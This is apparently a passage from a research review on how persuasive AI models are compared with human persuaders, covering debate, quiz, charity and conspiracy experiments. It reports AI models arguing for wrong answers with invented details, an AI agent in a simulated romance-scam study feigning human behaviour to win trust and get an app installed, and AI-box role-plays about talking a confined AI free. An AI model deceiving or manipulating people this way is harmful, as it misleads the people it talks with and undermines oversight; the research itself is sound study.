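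Kalla and Broockman explain this pattern by noting that voters in a general election can follow a party label and, by late autumn, have heard most of the arguments they care about from the news. In primaries and local ballot measures, voters have no party label to follow, and campaigns did have effects there. The vote on closing the main street is a ballot measure, so the zero effect found in general elections probably understates how much a persuader could sway the undecided resident.

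A rival campaign's replies cannot explain why contacting voters had zero effect. The researchers chose at random which voters to contact, and the rival did not know which ones they were, so its messages reached contacted and uncontacted voters alike. But rivals may still have made voters harder to persuade by familiarizing them with both sides' arguments before the canvasser arrived.

Professional advertising does little better. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. On average, an advert moved the rating of the candidate it praised or attacked by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, a shift that could be due to chance. The largest positive effect on ratings in any week was 0.43 points,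 as corrected in *Errata*, a later note that left the paper's conclusions unchanged. Attack adverts did about as well as positive ones, and independents were no easier to persuade than loyal Democrats or Republicans.

Repetition did not obviously help either. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an $8.9 million programme that showed voters social media adverts for eight months, urging them to vote against Trump. The programme had no detectable effect on average turnout. The experiment did not measure which candidate people chose, so the adverts may still have changed some votes.

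More information helps a persuader most when the target knows little. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, ran four experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential race and found that voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Party loyalty alone would not easily explain that difference. An advocate with a thousand facts about parking therefore has an advantage over the resident mainly because she has hardly thought about parking. His advantage would be smaller with a shopkeeper who has followed the dispute for years.

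Information about the target is harder to use than it sounds. Working America ran early experiments to find out which kinds of voter responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those voters. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman (2017), this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, past experience and intuition would have. But the studies of the later, targeted canvassing were not randomised, and the two researchers warn that exceptional results like this one could be flukes. Matching persuaders to targets by background seems less promising. Across eight experiments, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) found that shared demographic characteristics did not reliably make conversations more persuasive.

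### Knowing how people misjudge

Governments have used research on human judgement to design nudges, such as reminders, simpler forms and default options. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any of the options. Many nudges are too transparent to count as manipulation, but they are the best-tested use of the psychology that an AI would have learned from its training data.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with 126 trials on 23 million people. The 126 included every trial by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research in government. The average nudge raised take-up, such as the share of people who enrol in a programme, by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

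DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap, roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication made worse by small trials. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest.

A hypothetical example shows how publishing only significant results could inflate the effect. Suppose a nudge really raises take-up from 26% to 27.4%. A trial with 430 people in each group has a standard error of about 3 points, so only a measured effect above about 5.9 points would be statistically significant. About one trial in 15 will exceed that threshold by chance, and those trials will show an average effect of about 7 points. If journals publish only those trials, readers will see an effect five times its true size. With 43,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, so almost every trial detects the effect and the published average is close to 1.4 points.

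The same problem underlies a dispute over a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by Mertens and colleagues (2022). It covered over 200 studies and 440 effect sizes, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, and put the average effect of nudging at about 0.4 standard deviations. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged moderate publication bias but still called nudging effective and widely applicable. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for the bias and found no evidence of an effect. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) drew a milder conclusion from the same data.

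The milder conclusion seems right. DellaVigna and Linos had complete records of the nudge units' trials, so selective publication cannot have produced the 1.4-point effect. But someone who learned about biases from academic journals would expect nudges to work about six times as well as they did in those trials.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found that political advertisers' theories about what persuades people did little to predict which adverts worked. Such theories hold, for instance, that adverts should provoke anger or feature testimonials from ordinary people. The study used a complete archive of 146 experiments that campaigns ran through Swayable, a testing company, covering 617 adverts and over 500,000 respondents. Features associated with success in 2018 were often not associated with it in 2020.

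Testing adverts was more useful. In the 2020 races below the presidency, the average advert moved voting intentions by 1.2 points, and the adverts' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If those effects follow a bell curve, a campaign that could identify its best advert would move voting intentions by about 2.0 points if it had made ten adverts, and about 2.5 if it had made a hundred. Shifts of that size could decide a close race, although Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside surveys.

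The doorstep researchers also found a method that worked before they knew why it worked. In Miami, canvassers asked voters to compare a transgender person's experience with their own. Later, a video of a transgender woman's story worked about as well without the comparison.

People who see the results of their attempts seem to learn from them. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' results, most forecasters guessed too high, but those who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. *Politicizing mask-wearing* reports that academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven public health messages better than laypeople did, but all three groups overestimated them.

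Human persuaders seem to differ little in skill, although averages could hide a few brilliant ones. People who believe such persuaders exist often cite the AI-box role-plays, in which one person played a confined AI and sometimes talked another into agreeing to let it out. The best-known players kept their transcripts private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI player won those games through argument, emotional pressure or something unrelated to the fiction. Even with the transcripts, a handful of games between volunteers would be weak evidence about other people.

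### Larger amounts of the same advantages

If these advantages work for an AI as they do for people, an AI should gain more from reaching many people than from persuading each one more strongly. The 230 canvassers in the three later doorstep experiments spoke to about 30 voters each, and an AI could hold all those conversations at once. *Deep canvassing using AI* offers early evidence that the effect per person would be similar. In that experiment, 1,111 Americans talked with an AI about either immigration or a neutral topic. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.13 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15. Five weeks later, 30–40% of the effect remained, or roughly 0.04 to 0.06. The human canvassers' full conversation about immigration had corresponding effects of 0.07 and 0.06 after a month. The comparison is loose because the canvassers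 turned up unannounced and some voters soon ended the conversation.

The evidence on human persuaders also suggests that an AI's larger stock of facts would help it persuade the resident, who knows little about parking and has no party label to follow, but would do very little to sway a committed partisan in the last week of a presidential race. Reading widely about biases should help only a little until the AI, or its developer, can test which tactics work.

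This extrapolation is weakest for time, because none of these experiments gave a persuader a year of daily conversation with the same person, and the eight-month advertising programme had no way to answer people's objections. A fraudster has to drop doubtful prospects to save time for better ones, whereas an AI could keep talking to all of them, including the 95 who replied but did not pay.

An AI could also learn from its results faster than any campaign. The adverts in the Swayable archive differed little in their effects, but people made all of them, and most were probably variations on familiar themes. An AI that adjusted every reply and learned from millions of outcomes might find tactics unlike any of them. An AI's advantages may also reinforce one another. In the immigration experiment, arguments alone had no detectable effect, but a conversation that combined them with stories did.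 Few studies vary several advantages at once, and adding up their separate effects could underestimate how persuasive an AI with all of them would be.

The human results may also overstate how well persuasion works outside experiments. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that experiments exaggerate what campaigns achieve because they isolate one message from the noise of real politics. Many experiments on AI persuasion also isolate one message, and they ask for people's opinions as soon as the conversation ends. Working America's 6-point effect in Ohio also came from a survey soon after the conversation, and it had disappeared by election day.

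## Contests between AI and ordinary human persuaders

Researchers have also given AI models and ordinary people the same persuasive task and compared the results. Most of the people were online workers earning a few pounds, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The AI was clearly more persuasive in some studies and no better than the humans in others. The studies tested different models on different tasks, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

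### GPT-4 in a timed debate

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid 900 Americans about $3 each to take part in one debate. They tested GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. An early version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, appeared in March 2024, so this contest shows AI as it was nearly three years ago.

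A computer paired each participant with GPT-4 or another participant and assigned a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. Both debaters had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. The next table compares the other three kinds of opponent with a human who could not see this information.

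| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% increase is in the odds that a participant finishes above a given point on the scale, where higher numbers are closer to the opponent's side. Suppose 20 in 100 people who debate a human finish above 3. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.453, or about 31 people in 100. So about 11 more people in every 100 would finish above 3 if they debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data, a smaller difference than readers might expect from "81%".

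The study's other headline figure, 64.4%, restates the same result. If one person debated GPT-4 with access to personal data and another debated a human, the first would finish closer to their opponent's view in 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 64.4% of cases, leaving out ties. An even contest would give 50%. By the same formula, GPT-4 without personal data would win about 55% of the time, but the confidence interval runs from about 46% to 64%, so it may have been no better than the humans.

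Salvi and colleagues first concluded that the personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive, but withdrew that conclusion after finding a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that the odds of persuasion were 48.7% higher with the data than without, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The data may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with far larger samples in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*.

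GPT-4's human rivals were also easier to beat than they appear in the table. Participants who debated a human, or GPT-4 without personal data, tended to move away from their opponent's view and towards the side they had been told to argue. Participants may persuade themselves of a position by defending it for ten minutes, whereas the undecided resident in the main street dispute would mostly read and ask questions.

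GPT-4 wrote less than the humans, because the researchers told it to write only one or two sentences per stage, so volume cannot explain its result. The timed stages also removed most of the benefit of replying quickly. But the humans had no time to prepare and no extra time to use the personal data. Many also had to argue for views they did not hold. That seems to have mattered little, because GPT-4 with personal data still won when the researchers looked only at opponents who agreed with their assigned side. GPT-4 also did not need to pass as human, since about three-quarters of the people who debated it recognised it as an AI.

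### A quiz with money at stake

A flat fee gives people little reason to argue well. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered the most persuasive humans a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. They ran the experiment in February 2025 with 1,242 Americans and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each, and the most accurate won a £10 bonus. Some worked alone. The others spent two to three minutes per question chatting with a persuader, either a human or Claude, without knowing which. For each question, a computer assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders saw the right answer, except on questions about future events, such as the weather in New York, for which they saw the recent trend.

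| | Alone | With a human | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Compliance, right answer | | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Compliance, wrong answer | | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Compliance, all questions | | 59.9% | 67.5% |

Compliance is the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader wanted, and much of it would occur without persuasion. People working alone got about 70% of questions right, so a persuader with no influence would still get about 70% compliance when assigned the right answer and 30% when assigned the wrong one, or 50% overall. Human persuaders raised compliance about 10 points above that baseline and Claude raised it about 17.5, a difference of 7.6 points.

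Claude's advantage was larger when arguing for wrong answers, perhaps because honest persuaders can add little when people already get most questions right. When Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the questions that nearly everyone got right alone, Claude's lead in arguing for right answers fell to 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Its lead in arguing for wrong answers stayed at almost 10 points.

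The human persuaders and Claude both knew the answers to the trivia questions, but Claude could support an answer with more convincing detail. One question was whether Darwin's ship was called the Beagle, and the persuader had to argue that it wasn't. A human said that Darwin had sailed on the Terrier, which the boat builder had named after his favourite breed of dog. Claude swapped two real ships, putting Darwin on the Endeavour and Captain Cook on the Beagle, and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

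Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and fell by about one point per question, while compliance with the human persuaders stayed level. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Compliance with Claude was 72.6% before this happened and 60.5% afterward, whereas compliance with human persuaders hardly changed. Quiz takers knew some of the answers, and within a few questions they seem to have caught Claude misleading them and started to discount what it said, much as Mercier's account of vigilance would predict.

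A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gave a weaker result. The researchers recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study on the two types of question that both studies used. Overall compliance was 62.6% for DeepSeek and 59.3% for the humans, a gap that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was clearly ahead only when arguing for wrong answers, where compliance was 34.7% compared with 28.2% for the humans. Even that comparison is uncertain because participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. DeepSeek's effect on quiz takers' accuracy is better established because the follow-up had its own group who took the quiz alone. DeepSeek lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 8.3 points when it argued for right ones.

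### Conviction or volume

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded more people partly because it expressed more conviction. They counted how often each persuader used eight "maximisers", such as "absolutely" and "completely". Claude used about 0.15 more of them per 100 words than the humans did, and each additional maximiser per 100 words was associated with about 10 points more compliance. Claude's more emphatic wording could therefore account for roughly 1.5 points of compliance (0.15 × 10).

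When the researchers analysed five features of the text together, maximisers accounted for 1.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7) of the total 7.9-point advantage, or less than a fifth. Claude wrote about 700 words per quiz, so a difference of 0.15 per 100 words comes to about one extra maximiser, such as "absolutely", in the whole quiz, which probably did not change anyone's mind. Claude's extra maximisers may be a sign of a confident manner that the count mostly missed, since the list leaves out "definitely", a word Claude used repeatedly in the sample chats the researchers published. But DeepSeek used maximisers more often than Claude and was less persuasive.

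Claude may instead have been more persuasive because it wrote more, about 70 words per question compared with about 14 for the humans. In the joint analysis, word count accounted for an estimated 4.8 points of Claude's advantage, over three times as much as maximisers. The interval runs from −1.4 to 10.9, so volume may have had no effect or may explain the whole advantage. Few human chats can have been long enough to compare with Claude's. The conviction explanation is therefore plausible but weakly supported, and the 2026 trial against expert persuaders tested it again.

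### Why the average difference is close to zero

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched for every direct comparison between AI and human persuaders up to May 2025. Seven studies, including the debate and the quiz, met their criteria, with 17,422 participants in total. These studies gave 12 separate results, and the average difference between AI and humans was g = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093).

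Hedges' g expresses an effect in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, a g of 0.02 is half a point in the AI's favour. The interval runs from 1.2 points in the humans' favour to 2.3 in the AI's, so any average advantage was small.

Hölbling and colleagues found that about 76% of the variation between results was not due to sampling error (the I-squared statistic). The AI probably won in some settings and lost or drew in others. The average across settings is therefore a poor forecast for any particular one, and the narrow interval around it applies only to the average.

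The mix of studies also weights the average towards older and simpler uses of AI. Five of the 12 results come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models from 2022 or earlier, and in all five the AI wrote one short message and could not reply to the reader. Two of the five measured only how effective people thought a pro-vaccination message was. The newest model in the analysis is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. AI has since out-persuaded experts in conversation, so the average is no longer a guide to what AI can do.

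Hölbling and colleagues tested whether three features of the studies explained the variation in their results: the AI model used, whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, and the topic. None made a statistically significant difference on its own, and conversations did better than single messages by only about 0.05 standard deviations. When all three were analyzed together, they explained 82% of the variation between studies, and the advantage of conversation rose to 0.49 standard deviations.

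That would be a large effect, and it makes sense that an AI does better when it can answer objections. But the combined analysis estimates six numbers from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it could fit them well by chance. GPT-4 was the only model tested in both formats, since GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote only single messages and Claude took part only in conversations. The estimate for conversation therefore depends on comparing GPT-4's two results in the timed debates with two results from a study of AI-written stories about health, after an adjustment for topic. The analysis also ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

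### A week of friendly messages

The debate and the quiz took minutes, but in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested a week of contact by simulating the trust-building stage of a romance and investment scam. According to the paper, the human operators came from the first author's university, had six hours of training and participated as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers, with months of practice, would probably have done better. The study received wide press coverage in the summer of 2026, some of which described the operators differently. Greenberg (2026) reports in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that the researchers described the human operator as an expert in romance scams, and Prada (2026) refers to a "human scammer" in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human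 Scammers, Study Finds*.

Twenty-two participants, mostly from the university's community, texted two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days. They thought the study was about how people form relationships online, and agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each stranger. One was a human and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a seven-day plan adapted from scam playbooks and kept the conversation platonic. The researchers slowed the AI somewhat to make it seem human. It waited minutes before replying, made typing errors and went offline at night. It also sent a friendly message when a chat had gone quiet.

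At the end, participants gave the AI an average trust score of 3.78 out of 5 and the human 3.31 (p = 0.007, meaning chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher for reliability, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener". An AI can easily give that kind of attention without reasoning better than a person.

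On the seventh day, both strangers asked each participant to install an app. Ten participants (46%) agreed to the AI's request and four (18%) agreed to the human's. Because everyone received both requests, the statistical test depends on the people who agreed to only one. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, then six people agreed only to the AI's and nobody agreed only to the human's. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. If even one of the four refused the AI, that figure would rise to at least 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

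The requests also differed: the human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked people to try a productivity app that it claimed to have written. Some people would probably try a new friend's app as a favour but ignore a recommendation for a game. The researchers chose different apps because two identical requests might have made participants suspicious. The trust scores do not have this problem, so they are better evidence of the AI's advantage than the installations.

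Neither result shows how many people would have handed over money. Participants had also promised to keep talking, so the study could not test whether the AI would hold the attention of a stranger who was free to stop replying. Anthropic told Greenberg that the model is no longer available and that a newer one, Claude Opus 5, responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, and not the friendly chat they had tested.

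### How equal the contestants were

None of these experiments measured how well the persuaders reasoned. The models were probably not better than people at every kind of problem, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than any of them, still trailed the average person on visual puzzles. When a model won, something other than better reasoning may have helped it. But replacing the human with an AI changed several things at once, and these differed between experiments.

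| Experiment | Human persuaders | Speed and volume | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Online workers on a flat fee | Same timed stages, and the AI wrote less | Same personal data, where provided |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Online workers with a bonus for the best | Same time limit, but the AI wrote five times as much | Same answers or trends |
| Gressel and colleagues | University recruits with six hours' training | The AI delayed its replies but revived quiet chats | Same tactics and similar life stories |

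GPT-4 was roughly level with the humans when it had to be brief and had no personal data, and Claude was well ahead when it could write five times as much. That fits the idea that volume matters, although the model, the task and the pay also differed. Speed alone doesn't explain the gap in volume, since most people can type 14 words in half a minute and the human persuaders had at least two minutes per question. They may have run out of things to say, or may not have cared enough, since only the best persuaders received a bonus. An equally intelligent person who had prepared and was trying hard could probably have closed some of the gap.

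The quiz offers better evidence about parity between persuader and target. A computer randomly assigned participants to persuade or to take the quiz, so the two groups were equally intelligent on average. The human persuaders could see the answers or the trends, and they knew which answer they were supposed to argue for. With those advantages and a couple of minutes per question, they lowered the quiz takers' accuracy by 7.8 points when arguing for wrong answers. The quiz takers could win money for being right and knew that the advice might be unhelpful, but they were not allowed to look anything up, and their intelligence did not fully protect them. Claude, with the same information as the human persuaders, lowered accuracy by 15.1 points. The greater volume of its writing, its wider knowledge and its skill with words could each have contributed to the additional 7.3 points, but the experiment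 did not separate them.

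## The 2026 trial against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against much stronger human persuaders than those in the February 2025 quiz, who typed about 14 words per question for a small fee and the chance of a £10 bonus. They recruited world championship debaters and professional canvassers, let them prepare, and offered bonuses of £1,000. They also ran a version in which the AI had to write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters. This makes their trial the most direct test so far of how much speed and volume help an AI against a capable human rival.

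An earlier contest between AI and experts was close. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people judged each debate from an anonymised transcript. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. But the judges were scoring performances, and could admire a speech without being persuaded by it. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models and measured whether listeners' own opinions changed.

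### Four experiments

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers collected 18,978 conversations between 6,923 targets and either an AI or one of 295 human persuaders. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy, legalising assisted suicide or raising the state pension age. In the fourth, the persuader asked for charitable donations. Targets earned about £12 an hour, and in the first three experiments they could come back to discuss other issues.

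The persuader and the target took turns typing. The target could leave after the second exchange, and no conversation went beyond ten exchanges. In the policy experiments, the median conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes.

The AI persuaders were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o) and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.6 and 4.1). All of them now have successors. For the policy conversations, the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments. The next table shows how many more points the AI moved its targets than each group of human persuaders did.

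| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Online workers, not selected for skill | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Online workers who had come through a four-round persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |

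The experts had good reason to try. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners. They also received the issues a week in advance. The debaters practised in conversations with real targets for about an hour and a half in total, but were not told how persuasive they had been.

The human persuaders differed surprisingly little in skill. In the table, champion debaters beat ordinary online workers by about 3.6 points, and the AI beat the champions by 4.6. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because persuading people in person had prepared them poorly for doing it in writing.

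The trial was poorly suited to identifying a single exceptional canvasser, though. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each type of human persuader, or roughly 50 for each of the 19 canvassers. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, one canvasser's average has a standard error of nearly 3. A canvasser as good as the AI would be about two standard errors above the others, and among 19 people a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

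In the first two experiments, people who had talked with a human were slightly more likely to drop out before giving a final rating, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers recalculated the AI's lead with an adjustment for the dropouts that gives the lowest plausible figure, and the lead was still above zero.

### Asking for money

People can change an opinion without spending money, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would give some away. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of the firm's canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each target decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

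Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The June version of the paper gave 17.2 and 6.4 pence, so some accounts call the AI "nearly" three times as effective and others "more than" three times.

Claude had instructions to use one tactic, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Targets rated it above the canvassers on that tactic and on six others, including stirring their emotions and getting them to plan how they would give. Claude may have used the other tactics without being told to. Targets who liked the conversation may also have given Claude high marks for everything, in which case the ratings are weak evidence of why people donated.

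Linch thinks the paper oversells this result, since the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound that the targets had just received. The firm's real donors gave an average of £36.50 each, presumably of their own money. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond what people say in a survey, but it is much less clear whether it would extend to a monthly direct debit.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

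In the second experiment, the debaters got a coaching tool meant to reduce the AI's lead. They could use it to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI still led by 4.1 points, compared with 4.6 before the coaching, and that difference is too small to credit to the tool with any confidence.

The researchers then throttled the AI. At full speed it wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters had averaged 51 words and 92 seconds. Delaying a reply is easy, but the models obeyed instructions about length only loosely, and some kept writing too much. The researchers therefore corrected the average as they went along. Call the debaters' average length E, the model's average so far M, and the share of the planned conversations already completed p. Each day the researchers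 asked the model for messages of length

(E − pM) / (1 − p).

If a model had averaged 61 words per message by the halfway point, for example, they would ask for (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5 = 41 words per message from then on, to bring its final average to 51. The throttled AI therefore matched the debaters' average message length, but not the length of each message.

Against the coached debaters, the throttled AI's lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

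Linch fairly says that the researchers kept helping the humans and handicapping the AI until the two were level. Throttling the AI closed about four points of the gap, far more than the roughly half a point closed by coaching the humans.

The AI's speed matters mostly because it allows longer messages. The debaters took 92 seconds to write 51 words, or about 33 words a minute. At that rate, a 294-word message like the AI's would have taken them almost nine minutes. People read roughly 240 words a minute, so a target needed about 75 seconds to read the AI's message, while a debater's target waited 92 seconds and then read for another 13. The AI's targets therefore spent less time on each message and got nearly six times as many words.

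### The case for information

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to identify fact-checkable claims in every persuader's messages and check them against web searches. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when throttled.

The throttled AI made about two-thirds fewer claims and used more than four-fifths fewer words per message. If both versions exchanged a similar number of messages, the throttled AI, which had the same knowledge but much less space, must have made nearly twice as many claims per word.

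Targets noticed the loss of information most. In the June version of the paper, throttling lowered their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well the persuader understood them and how much they had enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7 points. If the AI had been winning mainly through charm, and throttling had reduced that charm, the second pair of ratings should have fallen more than the first.

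Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, also predicted which persuaders did best. In the June analysis, it accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect across the human groups and AI models. The effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 would add about as much as going from 20 to 40. After the researchers adjusted for claim density, the remaining difference between humans and AI was 0.9 points (−3.0 to 1.1), which could be due to chance. When they included the throttled AI, the difference was 1.4 points in the other direction (−0.1 to 3.0).

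The rival explanation from the quiz experiment, that AI persuades by sounding more convinced, did not hold up in this trial. The effect of throttling also counts against it. A model's message can sound just as confident in 51 words as in 294, so if a confident tone had been the main reason for the AI's success, it should have kept more of its lead with shorter messages.

The evidence that information matters is fairly good but has gaps. The researchers capped the length and speed of the AI's replies together, so they cannot separate the two effects. Length was probably more important, because a delay does not remove any claims from a conversation in which people take turns. But a target who waits a minute and a half for every reply may get bored and pay less attention, which would weaken the AI for a reason unrelated to information.

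Throttling also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points in the June version, which could affect how persuasive it was. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought a person had written them. Those who knew they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a chatbot. Nobody told Hackenburg's targets who was writing, but 294 words in under a second strongly suggests an AI. Throttling may therefore have made the AI less persuasive partly by making it look less like an AI.

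The link between claim density and persuasion is a correlation, and the 89% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from comparing the averages of only a handful of groups. The fit was also 89% among the humans alone, but four unrelated points would fit a straight line that well about 6% of the time. Groups that made more claims probably differed in other ways too. A champion debater knows more than an online worker and also structures an argument better, and the correlation would reflect both advantages.

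The researchers told the models to persuade with information, which helps explain why the models produced so much of it. The trial shows only how an AI with those instructions won. An AI that relied on stories or flattery might have won in a different way, or lost.

### Claims that only sound like facts

The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), finds the role of information reassuring. In his view, if facts are what persuade people, people are more reasonable than pessimists suppose. An AI can then persuade them only of what somebody can reasonably claim about the world, and it might even leave them better informed.

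The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and targets were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. They seem to have responded to specific detail that sounded checkable, whether or not it was true. An advocate who invents the sixth town's parking figures may do about as well as one who looks them up, as long as the resident doesn't check.

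In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by having 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could both raise and lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People it argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative than did people it argued out of one. Telling the AI to say only accurate things greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, so developers can give the truth an advantage it apparently doesn't get from listeners.

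Stafford may still be right about some AI systems. In the expert trial, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues add that much human advocacy is already selective or misleading, so the effect on what people know depends on which persuasion the AI replaces. A resident who would otherwise have heard from a careless campaigner might learn something from a careful chatbot.

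The count of claims also doesn't show where they came from. Thirty-seven claims could rest on 37 sources or on three. If they rested on three, a target who took each claim as separate evidence would make the same mistake as the judge with ten witnesses. Outsiders can check the sources only in the 24 conversations the researchers have published.

### A tie with champions

By a rough estimate, speed and volume explain nearly all of the AI's lead over coached champions and about half of its lead over laypeople. With its speed and volume limited, the AI tied with the champions. Those limits reduced its persuasiveness by about 4 points, and at full speed it led random laypeople by 8.2 points. Subtracting the first figure from the second suggests that the limited AI would still beat an ordinary person by about 4 points, though the subtraction is only roughly valid because the figures come from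 different experiments.

The other half is harder to explain because nobody matched the AI and the humans for reasoning ability, and champion debaters probably reason better than most people. The throttled AI may have tied with them because it reasons as well as they do, or it may reason less well and have compensated with knowledge and skilful wording.

On the first reading, the AI and the champions were about equally intelligent, and the AI beat them only when it could write more. On the second, an AI no more intelligent than an ordinary person matched the champions through other advantages, even without using its speed. The trial doesn't show which reading is correct. On either reading, being free to write long, instant messages gave the AI about 4 more points in a typed conversation, more than the 3.6-point gap between a champion and an ordinary online worker.

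The value of speed depends on having something to say. The throttled AI kept its knowledge but could use less of it. The trial did not test the reverse, an AI that kept its speed but had only the facts a debater would have. Such an AI might have filled its 294 words with padding. Speed and knowledge probably increase each other's effect, in which case the 4 points don't measure the value of speed alone.

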